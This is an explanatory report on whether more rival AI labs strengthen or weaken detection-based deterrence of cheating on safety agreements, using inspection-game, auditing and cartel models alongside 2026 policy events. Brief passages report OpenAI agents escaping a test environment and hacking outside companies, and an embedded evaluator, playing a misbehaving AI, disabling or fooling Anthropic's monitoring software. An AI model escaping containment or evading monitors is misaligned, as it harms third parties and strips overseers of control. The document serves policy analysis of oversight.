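# How the number of rival AI labs changes the deterrent value of detection

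## What makes detection a deterrent, and who watches AI labs today?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. They compete hard, but in 2026 several of their leaders said the whole field may need to move more slowly or under common rules. A safety agreement is any shared commitment among labs, voluntary or legal, to limit development or follow safety rules. A lab that holds back while its rivals continue falls behind, so each lab has a reason to defect, meaning to break the agreement secretly while appearing to comply.

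A lab may stay honest out of conviction, out of habit, or because it expects that cheating would be discovered. Deterrence is the part of its restraint that comes from this expectation. Its strength depends partly on n, the number of labs that the agreement binds, but it is not obvious whether more labs strengthen or weaken it. Inspectors with twelve labs to visit see less of each than inspectors with two. But twelve labs also employ more people who might talk, and each cheater has eleven competitors who might notice something. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on verifying AI restraint, the economist Li Gan (2026) repeats the usual presumption that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few, and credits it to the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane. That is a reasonable place to start, though it concerns cooperation in general rather than detection.

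### The deterrence threshold

Whether the prospect of detection deters a lab from cheating depends on three quantities. The gain from cheating, g, is how much better off a lab is if it cheats unnoticed than if it complies. The loss if caught, l, is how much worse off it is if others discover the cheating and respond than if it complies. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers the cheating and traces it to the lab in time for others to respond.

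Each part of that last definition matters. An inspector helps little if they learn that someone has trained a forbidden model but can't tell who, or if they identify the culprit a year after the model has given it an unbeatable lead. Gan takes the point about timing from nuclear arms control, where a 1989 US government assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

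Let V be the value of complying. Then:

- Complying brings V.
- Cheating brings V + g with probability 1 − p and V − l with probability p, for an average of V + (1 − p)g − pl.
- Complying pays at least as much when pl ≥ (1 − p)g, that is, when **p ≥ g/(g + l)**.

The right-hand side of the last line is the deterrence threshold, the lowest detection probability at which cheating has no expected net gain. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 10%. If a cheater has nothing to lose, it is 100%, so only a perfect inspection would deter them.

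The derivation assumes that the lab is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, and that it knows p. In practice, deterrence depends on what the lab believes p to be, so a lab that overestimates its secrecy may cheat even when the inspector is very good.

### A worked example

Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development but could each secretly continue. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats unnoticed gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater faces a contested race with a payoff of 1.0. So g is 0.7 and l is 1.5, and the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

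In the payoff calculation, each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, with control split evenly unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, an unnoticed breakout 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the race 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control and that the other inputs are also illustrative, so the 32% threshold is not an estimate for real labs. Halving the loss from being caught would raise the threshold to 48%, and doubling it would lower the threshold to 19%.

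In this model, the only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. That threat is believable because the other country does better by racing (1.0) than by sitting still while the cheater advances (0.6). With only two countries, it is also clear who has to respond.

Deterrence at the 32% detection threshold is weaker than it may sound, because about 68% of attempted breakouts would still go undetected. The threshold is based on incentives, so it offers little protection against a party that miscalculates or wants the lead much more than the payoffs assume.

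Better protection requires more monitoring. In Gan's model, findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires about 0.032 findings a month, and a 90% chance requires about 0.19, six times as much. Neither country would agree to the higher rate, because in the example monitoring uses up the entire gain from cooperating once it passes 0.056 findings a month. At that limit, the chance of detecting a breakout within 12 months would be about 49%.

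The time available for detection also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing. The country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to overtake the other in secret at the outset, but only 5.74 months after two years. Over the same period, the chance that a given level of monitoring detects the attempt in time falls from 32% to about 17%. Gan therefore finds that cooperation in the example can last only until month 18.9.

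Similar rivals are harder to deter in this model. If the country behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Competing labs within one country may well resemble this case more than the main one. But Gan models only two players throughout, so the results don't establish what happens with six labs or a dozen.

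### What binds the labs in December 2026

No agreement of the kind that Gan models exists. What exists is a request, a voluntary accord and a few state laws.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week later, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacks such tools, and that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

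In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on its first day and counted 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now houses the lab xAI, was conspicuously absent. By September, Musk was among the industry leaders who said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the same weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

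The accord followed on September 29. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
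- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no stated penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

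The companies later added dates to their pledges. Each has now promised to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

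The federal government's role is less clear. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, agreed these dates with the companies, but when Trump announced it in October, he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the White House to publish it so that Congress could see what it was building on.

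State laws impose firmer requirements. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

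None of these measures limits the pace of development, though the July signatories asked for the means to do so. The Accord and the state laws cover how a lab checks its models and what it tells others. Legislators who sponsored the three state laws evidently saw this gap. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify. The closest thing to a limit has been federal intervention in particular releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another. Those steps held back products but did not cap the training of the next model.

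A lab that secretly speeds up its research today therefore breaks no agreement. It can defect in narrower ways, such as misleading an auditor or hiding an incident it must report. The legal part of l is small for that kind of cheating. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that New York's law covers. If the fine were the only loss, and hiding an incident were worth $10 million to the lab, the threshold would be 10/11, or 91%. The real loss would be larger because customers, investors and legislators would also react, but no agreement or law sets its size.

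### How many labs are there?

The answer depends on who counts as a lab.

| Definition | Number in December 2026 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Accord | 6 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Large American developers under the state laws | about 6 to 8 (an estimate) | the six signatories, perhaps with Amazon and Microsoft |
| Chinese and open-weight developers | at least 5 | Moonshot, Huawei and Xiaohongshu in China; Mistral in France; Amazon |

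The count of six includes Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the other five. The middle row is an estimate because the state laws set criteria and do not name companies. All eight firms easily exceed the $500 million threshold, but it is uncertain whose models are advanced enough to qualify. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, which should eventually produce a more reliable count.

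The bottom row is the least certain, and 5 is a minimum. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. Whether these developers belong at the frontier depends on how far behind the best models they can be and still count. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo about six. A two-month cut-off would exclude both. Huawei and Xiaohongshu are on the list because their systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported that July.

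Two smaller American companies, Thinking Machines and Inherent, also had staff among the July signatories. Including them and removing overlaps brings the total to at least 14. So n could be 6 for an agreement among the Accord's signatories and more than twice that for one that tried to cover the field. A lab outside an agreement cannot defect from it, but it still competes with the labs inside, which therefore lose more by holding back.

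### Where the number enters

The number of labs, n, affects the comparison between p and g/(g + l) in four ways. One is by changing scrutiny per lab, the inspection effort each lab receives in a given period. If inspectors' time and staff do not grow along with n, each lab gets less scrutiny and p falls.

Outside observers and leaks may push p back up, because more labs mean more competitors, suppliers and employees who could notice something. Outsiders do sometimes notice first. Nolan reports that in July, Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But the intrusion was an accident, not a defection, and Hugging Face had a strong reason to look because it was the victim.

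The number of rivals also changes the stakes. A secret lead over one rival is not worth the same as a lead over thirteen, so the gain g depends on n, and the loss may not grow at the same rate.

Much also depends on how the other labs respond when they discover cheating. In Gan's example there is a single rival, and its response accounts for all of l. With many labs, each may leave the response to another, so the cheater loses less and the threshold rises. Or the discovery may lead other labs to abandon the agreement too, which would hurt both the cheater and the labs that had complied.

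## Does each lab get less scrutiny when there are more of them?

Suppose inspectors can make two visits in each period, however many labs there are. They pick two different labs at random, and a visit to a cheating lab has a 90% chance of exposing it. With n labs, each has a 2/n chance of a visit, so the detection probability for a cheating lab is 0.9 × 2/n, or **p = 1.8/n**.

| Labs (n) | Detection probability (p) | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
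|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 12 | 15% | 5.7 |
| 14 | 13% | 6.8 |

Two visits are enough to reach the 32% threshold in Gan's example when there are five labs, but not when there are six. The sixth lab also lowers p for the other five, so all six now have a reason to cheat.

The ratio of visits to labs matters more than the specific number of labs. With six labs, inspectors could restore deterrence by raising their budget from 2 visits per period to 2.12. They need about one more visit per period for every three labs that join, so 14 labs would take five.

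The calculation understates the chance of detecting longer secret training runs because it gives inspectors only one period to find the cheating. If a run lasts three periods, inspectors have three chances to catch it, and the chance of detection is 34% even with 14 labs, provided that each visit has an independent chance of success. That figure may be too high, since a lab that hides its work well enough to get through one visit could get through the next the same way.

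### Why visits have to be unpredictable

On a fixed rota, each of six labs would still get a visit in one period out of three. But it would know which period, and could cheat in the other two with no risk of a visit.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced it in 1962 and 1963 with Cold War arms control in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the goal as an inspection scheme that ideally leads the other side to obey the rules. It assumes that anyone who cheats does so strategically.

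In Dresher's version, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The lab can count the visits and picks at most one period in which to cheat. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the inspector is certain to come this period, the lab should wait. But if the lab is certain to wait, the inspector should save the visit, and then the lab should cheat. The only stable solution is for both to act at random, with the right odds.

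Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) derives a solution in which an inspector with one visit and T periods left (at least two) should inspect now with probability 1/(T + b), where b is the penalty for a caught violation divided by the reward for a successful one. If there are two periods and the penalty equals the reward, then b = 1, and the inspector comes in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second.

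- A lab that cheats in the first period wins 1 two-thirds of the time and loses 1 one-third of the time, for an average of 1/3.
- A lab that waits can cheat freely in the second period if the inspector has already come, which happens one-third of the time. Otherwise it behaves. The average is again 1/3.

The lab can't improve its result by choosing when to break the rules, but it still comes out ahead because one inspection is too few for two periods. The inspector can do better by committing in advance to the odds of inspecting. Von Stengel shows that the lab then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. It may break them after the last one, when it knows that no more are coming.

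With several labs, a visit to one can create this problem at the others. If six labs know that inspectors have two visits per period, and they tell each other when they are visited, then after the second visit all six know they are safe until the next period. Inspectors can prevent this by hiding how many visits remain, or by making a fresh random draw each day so that labs can't use past visits to predict later ones. Inspectors also have a reason not to save too many visits for late in the period. Avenhaus (2004) points out in *Applications of Inspection Games* that an inspector who fails to deter a violation wants to detect it as soon as possible.

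### How violators protect one another

The capacity to investigate and penalize violations after inspectors find them is also limited. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer modelled this problem in 2009, starting from the premise that punishment is scarce, costly and painful, so the best strategy deters people while punishing as few as possible (abstract in Computational Legal Studies, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, 2009).

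For example, suppose a regulator sees every violation by six labs but can penalise only one lab per period, which it picks at random from the violators. A lab that cheats alone is certain to be penalised. If k labs cheat, each has a 1/k chance of being penalised, so every additional violator lowers the risk for the others.

If three labs are cheating, each has a 33% chance of a penalty, which is just above the 32% threshold, so they stop. If four are cheating, the chance is 25%, so they carry on. The other two then do better by joining in, and the chance falls to 17%. The same budget supports two stable outcomes, one in which nobody cheats and one in which everybody does. The outcome depends on how many labs were cheating at the start.

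The tipping point stays at four defectors however many labs there are. Four is two-thirds of a group of six but less than a third of a group of 14, so a larger group can tip into general cheating after a smaller share of its members defect.

A temporary increase in enforcement can restore compliance. If the regulator could penalise two labs per period, each of the six cheaters would face a 33% chance of a penalty and would stop. The regulator could then return to its old budget, because a lab that cheated alone would again be certain to be penalised.

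Kleiman and Kilmer's other remedy needs no extra budget. The regulator announces that it will penalise lab A whenever A cheats, lab B if B cheats while A complies, lab C if C cheats while A and B comply, and so on. Lab A is certain to be penalised if it cheats, so it complies. B is then certain to be penalised if it cheats, so it complies too, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining lab. If every threat is believable, all six comply and the regulator penalises nobody. Kleiman called this dynamic concentration. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* recommends it against insurance fraud, and stresses that the authorities must warn potential violators first and then act swiftly against a few.

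The remedy only partly suits AI labs, because it solves a shortage of penalties and assumes that the regulator can see who is cheating. If inspections are scarce and the regulator concentrates them on labs A and B, the other four learn that nobody is inspecting them. A regulator could still use a priority list to decide which suspicious reports to investigate in depth, if a less intensive system, such as incident reporting, covered every lab. It would also have to avoid the high-violation outcome from the start, because later penalties might have no effect on a lab that gained a decisive lead while violations were high.

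### Information has to grow with the group

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies when cooperation can last in a group whose members interact repeatedly. This bears on whether a large group of labs could hold to an agreement by watching the overall result, without checking each member.

Suppose a single alarm sounds whenever any lab breaks a rule, but doesn't identify the lab. If nobody ever makes a mistake, the alarm can deter cheating in a group of any size, because each lab knows that its own cheating would set it off. But if each lab accidentally breaks a rule in 5% of periods, cheating makes a difference only when no other lab has already set off the alarm. The chance of that is 95% with two labs, 77% with six, 51% with 14 and less than 1% with 100. In a big enough group, the alarm sounds in almost every period whether or not a particular lab cheats,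 so it does little to deter cheating.

The general result depends on the number of players N, their impatience 1 − δ (where δ is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one), and the channel capacity C, which is the most information that the group's signals can carry about what its members did. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is very large. More exactly, the average temptation that an agreement can restrain is at most a constant times the square root of δC/((1 − δ)N). If the number of players quadruples while δ and C stay the same, this limit falls by half.

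So information has to grow roughly in proportion to the group, unless its members become more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that random audits are close to the best possible system. If each member faces a fixed chance of an audit, total information grows with the group, and patient members can sustain cooperation as long as the audits also make up for a small extra factor, the logarithm of N. The two-visit calculation gives nearly the same requirement, but their argument is much more general.

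A real-world example is Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 producers. It can search the sugar shacks of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and eventually seize their farms. Punishing all producers for one producer's cheating would work much worse, because the patience that cooperation requires would then grow exponentially with the size of the group.

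Several assumptions limit what this implies for AI labs:

- Each player's mistakes are independent of the others' and never become vanishingly rare. Without mistakes, the single alarm would be enough.
- The most that a player can win or lose in one period does not grow with the number of players. If a cheating lab could take the whole market, and the market grew with the number of labs, the promise that enough auditing sustains cooperation would no longer hold.
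- The game goes on. A lab that expects its secret lead to end the competition has little to fear from later rounds.

The theorems also describe how requirements grow as groups become large. They don't establish that six labs are too many, or that 14 are.

### What happens to real inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long had to work within a limited budget. In recent years its inspectors have spent 13,000 to 14,000 days a year in the field covering roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about ten days per site. Its safeguards budget is around €150 million a year. Member states kept that budget almost flat after inflation through the 2010s, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew.

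But the agency doesn't spend ten days at every site. While the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in full force, inspectors spent about 3,000 days a year there, more than a fifth of the total, although Iran had fewer than 30 of the sites. Cameras and seals also cover many places between visits. A country with almost no nuclear material adds little work when it joins, whereas a new frontier lab may need as much checking as the existing ones. The IAEA's experience suggests that a fixed budget makes scrutiny unequal more than it makes it equally thin everywhere.

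AI evaluators are far smaller and newer. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government evaluators, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, about two years after its founding. The EU's AI Office had roughly 125 staff that year for all its duties, including testing.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, tested the capabilities of four models between September and November 2025 and assessed a fifth before release, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The five came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. METR was also seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. In its winter *Progress Report* (2026), METR said that by February models had nearly outgrown even its expanded set of test tasks.

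In the spring METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June explains that it reviewed all four broadly, with access to their most capable internal models. It tested only Anthropic more deeply, by having a researcher work from inside the company for several weeks. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort.

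The number of labs wasn't necessarily the cause of this apparent dilution. Access depends on what each company allows. Some testers had only days to study a new model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Many shared a single connection with a usage cap, and tests were becoming more expensive. A serious, unpublished software flaw for use in one cybersecurity test could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Faster releases and more capable models would have made evaluators' work harder even if the number of labs had stayed the same.

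These evaluations also had a different purpose from the visits in the calculation. They measured what models can do and how well companies control them. A lab could pass such a test while running a forbidden project elsewhere.

### Giving each lab its own evaluators

The dilution argument depends on all the labs sharing one inspection budget. If each lab hosts its own evaluators, a new lab adds scrutiny, so p doesn't have to fall as n rises.

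In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed making them a legal requirement.

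Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's team will have six people for four months, or two person-years of work.

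Inspectors could also track chips instead of companies. If a frontier training run needs a very large data centre and only ten exist, inspectors have ten places to watch whether six labs use them or 14. This helps most against secret training runs. It helps less if labs learn to train good models on smaller clusters, or if many labs share one data centre, because inspectors still have to work out whose run they have found. Tracking chips also wouldn't reveal that a lab had misled its auditor or hidden an incident.

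### Skilled people and independence

Money may not be the main shortage. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average about $400 million a year, roughly 27 times what METR was seeking for its three lines of work in 2026.

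The supply of experienced evaluators is harder to increase. A permanent team of six at each lab would take 36 evaluators for six labs and 84 for 14. That isn't many for an accounting firm, but these evaluators need to understand frontier training well enough to notice when something is missing, and the labs want to hire the same people. METR already appears on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's. If every new lab turns to the same few organisations, the labs will have to share a limited staff, just as they would a shared budget.

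Rivalry also limits what evaluators can tell anyone else. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Apollo works under broadly similar terms at OpenAI, which may request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator may therefore discover a violation but be unable to show the other labs enough evidence to convince them. More competitors would probably make companies more protective of confidential information.

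Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies give access voluntarily. An evaluator who depends on a lab for access or income may see a violation and stay quiet. Suppose a permanent auditor notices 90% of violations but reports only a fraction r of those. Then p = 0.9r, whatever the number of labs. This is better than sharing two independent visits among n labs if r is greater than 2/n. With two labs, a compromised auditor can never do better than the shared inspectors. With six, the auditor does better by reporting more than a third of the violations they notice, and with 14, more than a seventh. Large groups of labs can gain from auditors who are only partly reliable, though an auditor would have to report at least 35% of findings to reach Gan's threshold.

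AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, sets a higher standard. Evaluators should have no significant other business with the company, pay that does not depend on their findings, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report. Some present arrangements fit these conditions poorly. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

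The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. AI labs could pay into a similar fund, so that the money for inspection grew with the number of labs and no lab chose its own evaluator. But random assignment would send the same evaluators from one rival to the next, and labs that already redact findings to protect their secrets might object to that more than to the fee.

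## Do rival labs watch one another, and do more of them see more?

AI labs already study one another for commercial reasons. They test each other's new models, recruit each other's staff and buy from many of the same suppliers. If rivals sometimes noticed defections this way, p would rise without using any of the inspectors' time, and a larger group has more rivals who might notice.

Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of spotting a defection, independently of the others. A cheater among n labs has n − 1 rivals, so the chance that at least one of them spots the defection is p = 1 − 0.95^(n − 1). That is 5% with two labs, 23% with six and 37% with ten. With nine labs, p passes the 32% threshold from Gan's example even without inspectors.

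This assumes that a lab can start watching a new rival without watching the others any less. If each lab instead divides a fixed amount of attention evenly among its rivals, a cheater in a group of six gets a fifth of each rival's attention. If each of the five rivals then has a 1% chance of catching it, at least one will do so 4.9% of the time. In a group of 14, thirteen rivals with a 0.38% chance each will also catch it 4.9% of the time. The extra watchers make up for the reduced attention from each, so p stays at about 5% however many labs there are.

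Monitoring could also become worthless if rivals spread it across too many labs. Suppose a rival learns nothing about a lab unless it spends at least a quarter of its monitoring budget there. Splitting the budget evenly then works with up to five labs, but with six, each target gets only a fifth and p drops to zero. Assigning each lab one other lab to watch would bring p back to 5%. Without such a plan, they would probably all watch the leader, and the lab in sixth place could cheat undetected.

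Rivals may also rely on the same evidence. Suppose a defection leaves a visible trace 20% of the time, and each rival notices 25% of those traces. Each rival's chance of spotting the defection is still 5%, but p never exceeds 20%, however many rivals there are, because none of them can spot a defection that leaves no trace.

| Labs (n) | Independent rivals | Rivals with the same evidence | Rivals with a fixed budget |
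|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 18% | 5% |
| 14 | 49% | 20% | 5% |

In practice, labs' monitoring of one another probably mixes these cases. A lab with automated tests can run them on another competitor's model with little extra work, so its budget hardly limits how many models it tests, but every other lab can test the same models and may find the same things. Asking suppliers and former colleagues may turn up something nobody else knows, but it takes staff time.

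### Leaving the watching to others

Every complying lab benefits when somebody exposes a cheater, but only the lab that watches pays for the watching. Suppose watching costs a lab $10 million and is certain to expose a cheater, and exposure is worth $20 million to each of the cheater's rivals. A single rival would watch, but if there are several, each would prefer that another did it.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the rivals can't coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to watch at random, just often enough that the others don't care whether they watch. If the cheater has m rivals, and watching has a cost c and a benefit b, the chance that nobody watches is (c/b)^(m/(m − 1)). Here c/b is one half, so the detection probability falls from 100% with two labs to 75% with three, 58% with six and 53% with 14. Lenders have the same problem. Pearson's *Macroeconomics* explains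 that several banks that lend to one company may duplicate each other's checks, or rely on each other until no one supervises the borrower.

People in experiments are more public-spirited than this model predicts. In *Punishing free-riders* (2006), the economist Jeffrey Carpenter put 735 students into groups of five or ten for ten rounds, reshuffling the groups after each round. Each round, every student received 20 units of play money to keep or contribute to a common fund. Each unit contributed paid every member 0.375 or 0.75 units, depending on the session, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each individual did best by contributing nothing. The students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to penalise them, with each penalty point cutting the recipient's earnings by 10%. Carpenter varied whether students could penalise everyone else in the group, half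 of the others, one other member or nobody.

When students could penalise all or half of their group's other members, groups of five roughly maintained their initial contributions, while contributions in groups of ten rose to nearly 100%. But when each student could penalise only one other member, contributions were no higher than without penalties.

Students in the larger groups left some of the penalizing to others. They spent about 2.5 units less per round on penalties than students in groups of five, a large difference when the average was 2.81. But the larger groups had more people to impose penalties, which made up for each student spending less.

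The experiment's conditions favored large groups more than conditions in the AI industry are likely to. The students saw everyone's contributions accurately and for free, and paid only to punish. A lab has to pay to find out what its rivals are doing, and may never see half of them clearly. The same spending on punishment also removed more money in the groups of ten, because members of a larger group could earn more from the fund and each penalty point removed 10% of their earnings.

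### One monitor for everyone

If each of n labs watches every other, there are n(n − 1) watching relationships, or 30 with six labs and 182 with 14. A single monitor watching on behalf of all the labs needs only n relationships, so six in the first case and 14 in the second. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, used this kind of saving to explain why banks exist.

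*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) presents a simplified version of the model. A business wants to borrow $1 million from 10,000 investors with $100 each. Monitoring costs $200, so if every investor did it, they would spend $2 million to protect a $1 million loan. A bank can collect their money and monitor the business once, for $200.

The investors then have to trust the bank. Let K be the cost of monitoring a borrower once, and D the extra cost per borrower of giving the bank an incentive to monitor properly. If m investors would otherwise each monitor the borrower, delegation costs no more when K + D ≤ mK. Each of n labs has n − 1 rivals to monitor it, so the condition becomes **D ≤ (n − 2)K**. Two labs save nothing by delegating, even to an honest monitor. With six labs, keeping the monitor honest can cost up to four times as much as the monitoring before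 delegation becomes more expensive, and with 14 labs up to twelve times. The case for a common inspector therefore gets stronger as the number of labs grows.

Diamond's bank stays honest because it promises its depositors a fixed payment and goes out of business if it fails to pay, so depositors never have to look at its loans. Lending to many borrowers whose fortunes are independent makes failure rare, which lowers D. In the example, a bank with only two loans has a D of about $141,000 per loan, and its monitoring saves an expected $200,000 per loan by not shutting down businesses that could have kept going.

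This solution doesn't carry over well to AI. Depositors know when a bank hasn't paid them, but labs that get a clean report from an inspector can't tell whether there was nothing to find. They would need a check on the inspector, such as a second team that repeats a sample of the work.

### How price-fixers catch a cheat

Companies that fix prices face a similar problem. Each can gain by secretly offering a discount, and none can see the others' invoices. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that these companies have to infer cheating from its results. A seller that cuts its price wins customers, so its rivals should watch for customers leaving.

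Some customers leave a firm even when no rival is cheating, so it is hard to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose about 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky. A player who loses 400 rounds out of 1,000, when about 300 losses were expected, should suspect the die.

In Stigler's model, the sellers start out the same size, and each customer normally has a fixed probability, such as 90%, of staying with the same seller. A seller suspects a rival when the seller loses unusually many customers and the rival gains unusually many of them. Stigler set the limits for both the loss and the gain at one standard deviation above the average, and both are exceeded together by chance about 10% of the time. The model then calculates how much business a cheater can take while staying under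 the limits.

With 100 customers and two sellers, a cheater can safely take business worth 4.2% of its normal sales from its one rival. With ten sellers, it can take 5.4% from each rival, or about 50% from all nine. Because the amount it can safely take from each rival hardly changes, the temptation to cheat grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals, even though each rival is no less observant.

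If the nine honest sellers combine their records, the most the cheater can take without arousing suspicion falls from about 50% to about 29%. Stigler noted that sharing records costs more as the group grows, and that the cheater may be one of the sellers sharing them.

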